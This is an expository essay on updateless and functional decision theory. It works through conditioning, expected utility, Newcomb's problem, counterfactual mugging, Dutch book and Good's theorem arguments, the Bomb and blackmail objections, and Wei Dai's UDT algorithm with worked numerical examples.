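# Functional and updateless decision theory: conditioning on observations and maximizing expected utility

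## Conditioning, expected utility and the case that pulls them apart

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are theories of how an agent, whether a person or a computer program, should rationally choose what to do given what it believes and wants. Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares later described FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

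On the orthodox account of choice, an agent that learns something drops every possibility that the new information rules out, then picks the action with the best average result over the possibilities that remain. An agent that follows UDT or FDT also picks the action with the best average result, but it can keep giving weight to possibilities that it knows did not come about. The best-known arguments for choosing by averages assume that the agent has already dropped those possibilities, so it is not obvious that the arguments still apply to an agent that hasn't.

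### Worlds, priors and conditioning

A possible world is one complete way everything could have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes the actual world as one among many. Decision theorists rarely need every detail of a world. They sort worlds by the few facts that bear on a choice, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before a particular observation. Suppose you have lost your keys, and you think there is a 50% chance they are in the kitchen, a 30% chance they are in the car and a 20% chance they are at the office. You search the kitchen thoroughly and find nothing. How should you change these probabilities?

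The standard answer is to condition on what you have seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. You set the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero, so the kitchen goes from 0.5 to 0. You then rescale what is left so that it sums to one: the car goes from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the office from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In general, for an observation E with a probability above zero,

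P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

where P(X | E) is the probability of X given E. The car was one and a half times as likely as the office before the search and it still is, which seems right, since an empty kitchen tells you nothing about which of the other two places to favor.

Most Bayesians (roughly, people who use probabilities to measure degrees of belief) regard conditioning as one of two core rules for belief. The other is that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

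So far this concerns only what to believe, but people usually go on to choose actions using their updated beliefs, without noticing that this is a further step. Once you have ruled out the kitchen, you use the new probabilities to decide where to look next, and you give no weight to how things would have gone if the keys had been in the kitchen. An agent that evaluates its actions this way is updateful. An updateless agent also knows that the keys are not in the kitchen, but when it compares actions, it still counts how they would turn out in the worlds that its observations rule out.

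### Utility, lotteries and independence

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much an agent wants it. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for example a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of nothing. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example about holidays to show where such numbers could come from. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is set by the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that you would like exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The end points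 are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

This construction assumes that you value gambles by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for doing so in 1944. Their theorem places four axioms on an agent's preferences among lotteries. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth axiom is independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if utilities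 can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities for this to hold.

Independence is the axiom that matters most for what follows. Under this axiom, an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a mixture of A with some third option C to the same mixture of B with C. Suppose again that you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, and that you can choose between two tickets that depend on the same coin toss. The first sends you to Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. The second sends you to Bangkok on heads and Amsterdam on tails. Since the tickets are the same on tails, independence requires you to compare them by what they give on heads, and so to prefer the first, however you feel about Amsterdam. Independence is a condition on preferences among lotteries, and in this example nobody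 has observed anything yet.

People break the independence axiom in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or you can have $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 of them and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In a second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. Only a prize common to both options has changed, so switching violates independence. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake.

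Expected utility is nonetheless the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The essay *On The Independence Axiom* disputes the popular argument for it, which is that if you break the theorem's axioms, somebody can turn you into a money pump, taking your money through a series of trades that each look fine to you. The essay treats independence as the axiom the theorem's result mainly depends on, and the other three as relatively uncontroversial.

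A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it at home if the sky is clear" is a policy. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies. An agent can calculate a policy's expected utility before it observes anything. It works out the utility that following the policy would produce in each possible world, weights that utility by the world's prior probability, and adds up the results.

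You can decide whether to carry an umbrella by choosing a policy at breakfast, or by looking at the sky, conditioning on what you see and then choosing. Both methods lead to the same choice because what you carry under a grey sky has no effect on how your day goes under a clear one. The same is true of most everyday decisions, which is perhaps why few people feel the need to ask which method they are using.

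### Newcomb's problem

The rule of maximizing expected utility doesn't specify which probabilities to use. Decision theorists have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. You must decide whether to take only the opaque box or both.

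| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, an agent weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so the act counts as evidence about the world. In causal decision theory, the agent weights each outcome by the probability that it would result from the act, and ignores any correlation that isn't due to the act's effects.

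Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Using dollars as utility, the evidential theorist calculates that taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. The causal theorist replies that the opaque box is already either full or empty. If the chance that it is full is q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. She therefore takes both and usually gets $1,000.

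Causal theorists know that they do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports their answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box well before the predictor arrives, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

Newcomb's problem, however, does not test what an agent should do with an observation, because the agent sees nothing of the prediction before choosing. The two camps disagree about how to treat the agent's own act, but agents of both kinds condition on whatever they have observed before comparing acts. Challenging that practice requires a different case.

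### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov supplied one in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), another LessWrong post. Omega, a predictor who never lies and can work out what you would do even in situations that never arise, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails.

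Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. Your answer affects nothing else in reality, and you will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to build. You also knew nothing of the game until after the coin toss. Had you known, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega, which would have made paying the $100 cheaper than refusing. Without such a contract, you have only your own reasoning to go on. For readers who believe that quantum events split the world into many, Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic. It lands tails in almost all of those worlds too, so few other versions of you collect the $10,000.

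Now do the sum from before the toss, when heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. A policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, since Omega neither takes anything on tails nor gives anything on heads. Then do it again after seeing tails. Conditioning sends the probability of heads to 0 and the probability of tails to 1, so paying is worth

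1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100

and refusing is still worth nothing.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both sums use the same prizes, coin and rule of maximizing expected utility. They give opposite answers only because the agent conditions on tails in one of them.

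The result does not require Omega to be infallible. Suppose that on heads it predicts your answer correctly with probability r, whether you would pay or refuse. Before the toss, paying is then worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × r × 10,000, and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − r) × 10,000, because Omega will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. Paying has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.505, which is barely better than a coin toss.

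Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but here both refuse to pay. Once they have seen tails, paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. If you suspect that you might be a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, paying could bring in money, but the usual version of the problem sets that possibility aside. Both theorists would gladly have committed to paying if asked before Omega had examined them or tossed the coin. Dai's algorithm, which does no explicit conditioning, pays. In his version of the problem, Omega asks for money on heads instead of tails.

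Nesov left the matter open despite this calculation, closing by asking his readers whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could be an example of winning. They disagreed. One argued that if Omega told you it would have given you $10,000 but had foreseen that you would refuse to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another was unconvinced because the coin had already landed, the money was gone, and paying would not bring it back.

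One commenter raised a more technical objection by imagining a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If you have a chance p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. Another reader pointed out that an agent who dismisses No-mega because it has actually met Omega is conditioning on that observation, and must explain why it may not condition on tails as well. I think the better reply is that nobody has reason beforehand to expect No-mega more than Omega, though this makes the verdict depend on the prior and on how far back the agent goes to find it.

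However, that reply works only if the agent's prior made Omega at least a little over twice as likely as No-mega. At p = 0.5, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475, so an updateless agent would refuse.

Even without No-mega, the original case leaves two questions open. The first is whether an agent should stop caring about worlds that its observations rule out. Someone who refuses to pay says it should, because the heads world did not happen and a prize there is worth nothing to anybody. Someone who pays says the agent had good reason to care about both outcomes before the toss, and that learning the result did not make the plan to pay any worse.

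The other question is whether an agent that still cares about those worlds has reason to maximize expected utility. The reason to pay is the expected utility of $4,950, so the payer is relying on that rule. But the money-pump arguments for the rule concern agents who choose partway through a series of events and are assumed not to care about what can no longer happen. Dai's algorithm also maximizes expected utility, but he called that step a placeholder until someone works out the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

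## The view that an agent should condition first and then maximize

An agent who refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging is following the standard Bayesian rule for choice, which is to condition first and then maximize. After observing x, the agent values each action a by

EU(a | x) = Σ P(w | x) × u(a, w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and u(a, w) is the utility of doing a in world w. Every world without x has a probability of zero by this point, so it adds nothing to the sum.

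The rule combines a claim about belief with a claim about action, and a full defence has to support both. The most famous argument for conditioning assumes the claim about action.

### The Dutch book for conditioning

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as individually fair, but that together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis used one to argue for conditioning. In *Why conditionalize?*, he recalls writing the argument down in 1972 as a course handout, thinking it was already well known, though he could not find it in print. Paul Teller presented it in an article the next year, crediting Lewis.

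Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that this evening's forecast will predict rain (E), and a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow (H) if the forecast predicts it. If you conditioned on hearing such a forecast, your credence in H would be 60%. But you know that it will actually be 50%, perhaps because you always trust forecasters less once you hear them.

A bookmaker who knows this about you sells you two tickets in the afternoon. The first costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and he refunds the price if the forecast doesn't predict rain. The second costs $0.05 and pays $0.10 if the forecast predicts rain. Both prices are fair by your own probabilities. If the forecast does predict rain, he offers to buy back the first ticket for $0.50. That is exactly what you now think it is worth, so you sell. (If you would rather not trade at merely fair prices, he can sweeten each deal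 by a fraction of a cent and still come out ahead.)

| | Rain forecast, and it rains | Rain forecast, but no rain | No rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 |
| Selling it back | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | no offer |
| Second ticket | +$0.05 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Selling the ticket costs you $0.50 if it rains, because you sold it for $0.50 and it would have paid $1. In general, your loss is P(E) multiplied by the gap between P(H | E) and the probability you move to, which here is 0.5 × 0.1. The gap is zero only if you condition. If you were going to move to 70% instead, the bookmaker would make the same trades but swap buying and selling. Talbott's (2008) *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* works through a similar set of three wagers that loses two cents in every case.

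The scheme depends on the bookmaker knowing in advance how you will respond. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, a person who picks new probabilities only after learning E is not open to a Dutch book, however she picks them. Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, therefore states the result in terms of an "epistemic strategy", which consists of today's prices and a function from possible observations to revised prices. You could also avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If you know that you will sell the first ticket at a ten-cent loss whenever the forecast predicts rain, buying it is worth 0.5 × (−$0.10) = −$0.05 to you in the afternoon, so you should decline.

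Some Bayesians accept conditioning but distrust Dutch book arguments for it. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) rejects a Dutch book argument for Reflection as fallacious. Reflection is the principle that your present opinions should defer to those you expect to hold later. Maher instead defends conditioning by arguing that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a shift in your probabilities that violates Reflection.

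For an updateless agent there is a more basic way out. Suppose you are still going to move to 50%, but you act on whichever plan your prior favours. Your prior gives a probability of 0.3 to a rain forecast followed by rain, and 0.2 to a rain forecast followed by a dry day. A plan to accept the buy-back is therefore worth

0.3 × (−$0.50) + 0.2 × $0.50 = −$0.05

compared with a plan to refuse it. So you plan to refuse, and when the offer comes you do refuse. You are left with two tickets that you bought at fair prices. You may finish $0.45 ahead, $0.55 behind or $0.05 behind, and by your prior the average is zero.

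You never conditioned, yet you still avoid a sure loss. The bookmaker can profit only from people who act on their new probabilities, which an updateless agent doesn't do. As a defender of conditioning might point out, you did treat the ticket as worth $0.60 after hearing the forecast, just as somebody who conditions would. But you did so by asking which plan was best before you heard it, and an updateless agent pays Omega because it asks the same question.

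### Good's theorem

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice you are about to make. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the proof with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. You gain $1 if he wins and lose $1 if he doesn't, and you can listen to a free tip before deciding whether to bet.

Say the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that Red Rum has a 70% chance of winning if she forecasts a win and a 30% chance if she forecasts a loss. Without the tip, his chance is 50%, so the bet is worth nothing. With the tip, you bet only when she forecasts a win, and the bet is worth $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40. She forecasts a win half the time, so listening is worth $0.20. If the tip would never have changed your mind, listening would have neither helped nor hurt.

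In general, these are the two values to compare:

choosing now: max over a of Σ P(x) × EU(a | x)

looking first: Σ P(x) × max over a of EU(a | x)

If you look before choosing, you can pick the best action for each x you might see, instead of one action for every x, and a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. Giving each state the regime that suits it best raises total income at least as much as using one regime for the whole country.

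This result strongly supports the view that an agent should condition first. The second line is also the value of the best policy, so an agent who conditions on each observation as it comes and then maximizes will carry out a plan she would have chosen at the start, even if she does no planning.

The proof assumes that the observation takes no money or time and does not make the agent miss any opportunity. It also assumes that she will condition and maximize afterwards, and that she knows this in advance. The things she might learn must form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. Making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of her actions depends.

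Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can see its position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and you would lose. If the hand is at an even number, you would bet on odd and lose again. You can work this out before you look, so you are better off not looking.

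Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives several cases that involve predictors. In one, you can take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it's raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You initially think the two predictions are equally likely. If you are a causal decision theorist and don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you become confident, whatever the weather, that the predictor expected you to, so you take the black box, which was worth only $0.50 on average by your earlier probabilities.

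Good's theorem fails in a similar way in counterfactual mugging. An updateful agent who had to answer Omega before hearing how the coin landed would agree to pay on tails, for an expected gain of $4,950. If she hears the result first, for free, she refuses to pay on tails, and her expected gain falls to zero. The proof doesn't cover this case because what she would do on tails affects what Omega does on heads. The theorem supports conditioning first whenever what you do after one observation doesn't affect what happens after another. This condition holds for nearly all ordinary choices, but not for the ones in dispute.

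### Only one world is actual

For those cases, the defender of conditioning can argue more simply that you act in the world you are in. If the coin landed tails, paying will not make it have landed heads, and nobody in the heads world exists to receive a prize.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends causal decision theory, and likewise judges an act by what it can bring about. Neal describes versions of Newcomb's problem that could be run today, with a predictor who relies on statistical patterns and is right often enough for the causal and evidential theories to disagree. The predictor fills the boxes before the participant starts deliberating, so Neal concludes that the participant should take both. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious on a functionalist view of the mind.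 The participant could not tell whether they were the simulation, so taking one box might cause the predictor to fill it, and in that case causal decision theory recommends taking one.

Wolfgang Schwarz applied this idea to FDT. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his central example, a blackmailer knows something that would ruin you and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never be in this position again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already being blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side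 can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse, though people who would refuse may do better over their whole lives because blackmailers tend to leave them alone. A commenter on the post objected that FDT does worse only in situations that are impossible if the predictor is perfect, or unlikely if it isn't. Schwarz answered that he would rather test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them, and admitted that he could not prove his test was the better one. This dispute is much the same as the one over conditioning, since Schwarz takes the agent's situation as given, while the commenter weights each situation by how likely the agent was to end up in it.

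FDT would not always win even if agents were scored over their whole lives. Schwarz imagines someone who wonders whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and by following it he lives a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

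Schwarz accepts that it is often better to be the sort of person who doesn't give in to threats, but he would achieve this by changing what the agent wants. A causal decision theorist proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would also refuse to pay, which would deter blackmailers. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

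The standard theories rest partly on representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz also asked which of these constraints FDT gives up. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce carries over to FDT, but Schwarz doubted it. Joyce's theorem assumes that you evaluate an act by supposing that it takes place. But if you suppose that FDT recommends refusing blackmailers, then probably no one blackmails you and the refusal never takes place.

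### Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. If she predicted you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted you would take Left, she put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and you will never face another predictor.

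According to FDT, you should take Left. If your decision procedure output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the action that gets you the most when you are certain which state the world is in and what each action would get you. He has other objections, several about when two physical processes count as running the same algorithm, and he allows that major work might fix some of them. But he does not think any version of FDT could satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs.

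The defence of taking Left compares the two policies from the standpoint of someone choosing before the prediction. A policy of taking Right costs $100 whether or not the predictor errs. A policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case you die. If dying this way is as bad as losing D dollars, Left is the better policy as long as D is below about $100 × 10²⁴, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who puts the loss higher should take Right even by the updateless calculation. The example therefore depends on treating death as a finite loss, which expected utility theory ordinarily does.

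Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replied to MacAskill in the comments. He argued that a fair description of a decision problem has to include a way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over everything that could then happen. He compared objecting to Left because you can see the bomb to complaining that a bet was irrational because you lost it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in your favour.

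MacAskill anticipated a version of this reply and answered it with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill objected that an agent who maximizes expected utility by its prior would still have to order avocado. Demski pointed out that such an agent uses its prior to rank policies, and that ordering whichever you turn out to prefer is a better policy than always ordering avocado. Demski seems right, because an updateless agent can respond to what it tastes. Bomb is different because the predictor's behaviour depends on what you would do on seeing the bomb.

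Wei Dai was more troubled by the case. He noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left. A real bomb then means that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulation sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A person who cares only about herself would take Right, because taking Left kills her if she is real, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. UDT can't represent her preferences, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but less of a problem for designing AI systems.

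### Assessing acts and assessing dispositions

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. In chess, checkmate is the standard of success, and rules of thumb, such as not bringing your queen out too early, are a procedure for meeting it. He reads causal and evidential decision theory as standards for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over its life, and then judge acts by whether they conform to that procedure.

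Under his own proposal, Global CDT, you assess acts, dispositions and anything else separately, each by its causal expected utility. It can then be right to be someone who cooperates with others, and also right to betray them in a particular case. He won't call cooperating in such a case "rational irrationality", because nothing is both rational and irrational at once. Cooperating there is an irrational act that comes from a disposition it was rational to have.

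The blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). In one example, everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you and wakes you only if he predicts that you will cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. Waking up is very good for you, so you are better off being disposed to cut off your leg. But after thirty years you are already awake, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no sense in cutting off a leg to make waking more likely.

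A defender of conditioning can agree with much of what updateless theorists say about planning. Before Omega's coin lands, heads is still possible, so conditioning gives you no reason to ignore it, and you should bind yourself to pay if you can. If you sign a contract that penalizes refusal, paying may later be your best available act. If you instead acquire a disposition to pay that you can't shake off, you will hand over the $100. On this view, that payment is irrational even though acquiring the disposition was rational.

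Demski thinks the distinction makes the rival theories look worse. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would often choose FDT over its own theory if it could pick a procedure for later problems, while an FDT agent would choose FDT again. He wants the best procedure to lead to the best policy, and the best policy to consist of the best acts. His opponents see no reason why this should hold. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a late entry in a long exchange between a critic and a defender of FDT, treats this as the core of their disagreement.

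*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the predictor and the agent both depend on the same decision procedure. Someone who conditions first can grant this without accepting that it matters once the agent has seen the bomb. The peer-reviewed literature has not settled the matter. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present FDT using a case in which, they argue, the best action is one that causal reasoning ranks below another in every state of the world. Kocurek, writing as a causal decision theorist in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, identifies two main problems for FDT. He leaves the first, its counterintuitive verdicts, for another time, and argues that the second, how to reason about a mathematical function giving an output it doesn't give, is solvable.

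Whether agents can commit themselves in advance also affects which of them does better in these comparisons. In the comments on Bentham's Bulldog's LessWrong essay, one participant imagined a causal decision theorist who would steal from an employer's house, so the employer would never hire him. Another commenter agreed that this follows if he cannot commit himself beforehand. But the example also let him decide to follow FDT, which is itself a way to commit himself, so the commenter asked why he couldn't just commit himself not to steal.

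Dai made a concession to the condition-first view on the selfish version of Bomb. A commenter pointed out that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but imagined her replying that she had made no binding commitment, so it is rational for her to take Right. He said he wasn't sure how to answer her, unless someone could show something wrong with being selfish in that way.

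## Updateless decision theory: scoring whole policies with the prior

Someone who conditions first starts from everything she knows at the moment of choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai instead asked his readers to imagine that they are the decision algorithm of an AI. They can read their own source code, they have just received an input, and they must choose an output. The question is what the code should have been, so running it to see what it outputs doesn't help.

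### Dai's algorithm

S is the agent's source code. Its input X is a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and its output Y is a string that encodes what the agent does. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S on X as a subroutine receives Y and continues running. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of choosing Y.

The choice can also affect programs that never run S but contain other code that must give the same output as S, either on all inputs or on certain ones. Dai calls these effects logical consequences, and they can connect a choice to an earlier prediction.

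He then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to, so its code contains a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is a full record of what happens when one of these programs runs, so it is much like a possible world. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one history for each program.

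When the agent receives X, it goes through its possible outputs one at a time. For each Y, it estimates how probable every combination of histories would be if S returned Y on X. Dai writes this distribution as P_Y. The agent then calculates

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

and returns the Y with the highest total. The estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". No agent can work out every consequence of its own code, so it needs some way to form beliefs about them, and Dai left open how it would do so.

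If what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each history. These probabilities are the agent's prior. The agent doesn't change them when it receives X, and uses X only to identify which of its possible outputs it is now choosing.

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging shows how this works. Omega asks for money on heads in his version, and the agent begins with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure to find out what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the agent ends up with these balances:

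| What S returns on "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Giving comes out $4,950 ahead, the same margin Nesov found. If Omega is fallible, the agent has to examine the prediction procedure and judge its accuracy.

"Bayesian updating is not done explicitly in this decision theory," Dai wrote. Many of the programs on the agent's list never run S on the input it has received and don't otherwise depend on its output. They add the same amount to the total for every Y, so the agent can ignore them when it compares outputs, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others. But in counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads can't ignore the tails run, because Omega's prediction depends on what S returns.

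### Bayes' rule in the urn

Dai's next example concerns belief more than action. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S receives the colors drawn so far and returns a probability p that the next ball will be red. S scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it's white. These scores are never positive, and higher is better. The agent wants the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

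A Bayesian would divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives 5/10 for the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. Dai's agent should give the same answers. Consider what it should return after seeing one red ball. This answer affects the score only in orders that begin with red. Two ninths of all orders begin with red and then red, and five eighteenths begin with red and then white, so the answer contributes

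2/9 × log₂ p + 5/18 × log₂(1 − p)

to the average. This is highest when p = (2/9) / (2/9 + 5/18) = 4/9. The top of the fraction is the prior probability that the first two balls are red, and the bottom is the prior probability that the first one is. The agent has arrived at the conditional probability by asking which answer would score best on average, and nobody had to give it a rule for updating.

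Dai printed a run in which the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent finished with a score of about −7.98. It would get the same score whatever order the balls came out in, because there are 252 equally likely color patterns and the probabilities it gives to the colors that appear always multiply to 1/252.

Philosophers have used similar reasoning to defend conditioning. According to *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019), Greaves and Wallace argued in 2006 that conditioning maximizes the expected epistemic value of your later credences, as calculated from your prior. This argument and others like it directly concern plans for updating, not what you do when the evidence arrives. An updateless agent can therefore accept them, because conditioning is the best plan for forming accurate beliefs according to its prior, as it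 is in the urn example.

### Choosing every answer at once

In the urn example, Dai looked for the best function from histories to predictions, but his algorithm chooses an output for one input at a time. He assumed that these separate choices would produce the best function, because the algorithm accounts for logical connections between its runs. In February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample. He later quoted his explanation in the comments on *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series about updateless decision theory.

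In a simple case of the problem, an agent sees how a fair coin lands and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way.

| Request on heads | Request on tails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |

Suppose the agent sees heads and uses its mathematical intuition to conclude that it would ask for $10 on tails, whatever it does now. Asking for $20 would then get it nothing, so it asks for $10. If it sees tails and expects that it would ask for $10 on heads, it reasons the same way. Each request is the best response to the other, even though the agent could have received twice as much.

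*UDT1.01* explains the problem by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in a game. The players all have the same utility function, but such a game can still have a Nash equilibrium (a set of moves where no player can do better by changing only her own) that is worse for everyone than another set. If the players conditioned on what they saw, they wouldn't even have the same utility function, since each would care only about her own branch.

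An agent whose mathematical intuition already linked the two requests would ask for $20, but Dai's first algorithm doesn't guarantee such a link. The link also wouldn't help if Omega paid only agents whose two answers differ, because an agent sure of giving the same answer both times would expect nothing from either option.

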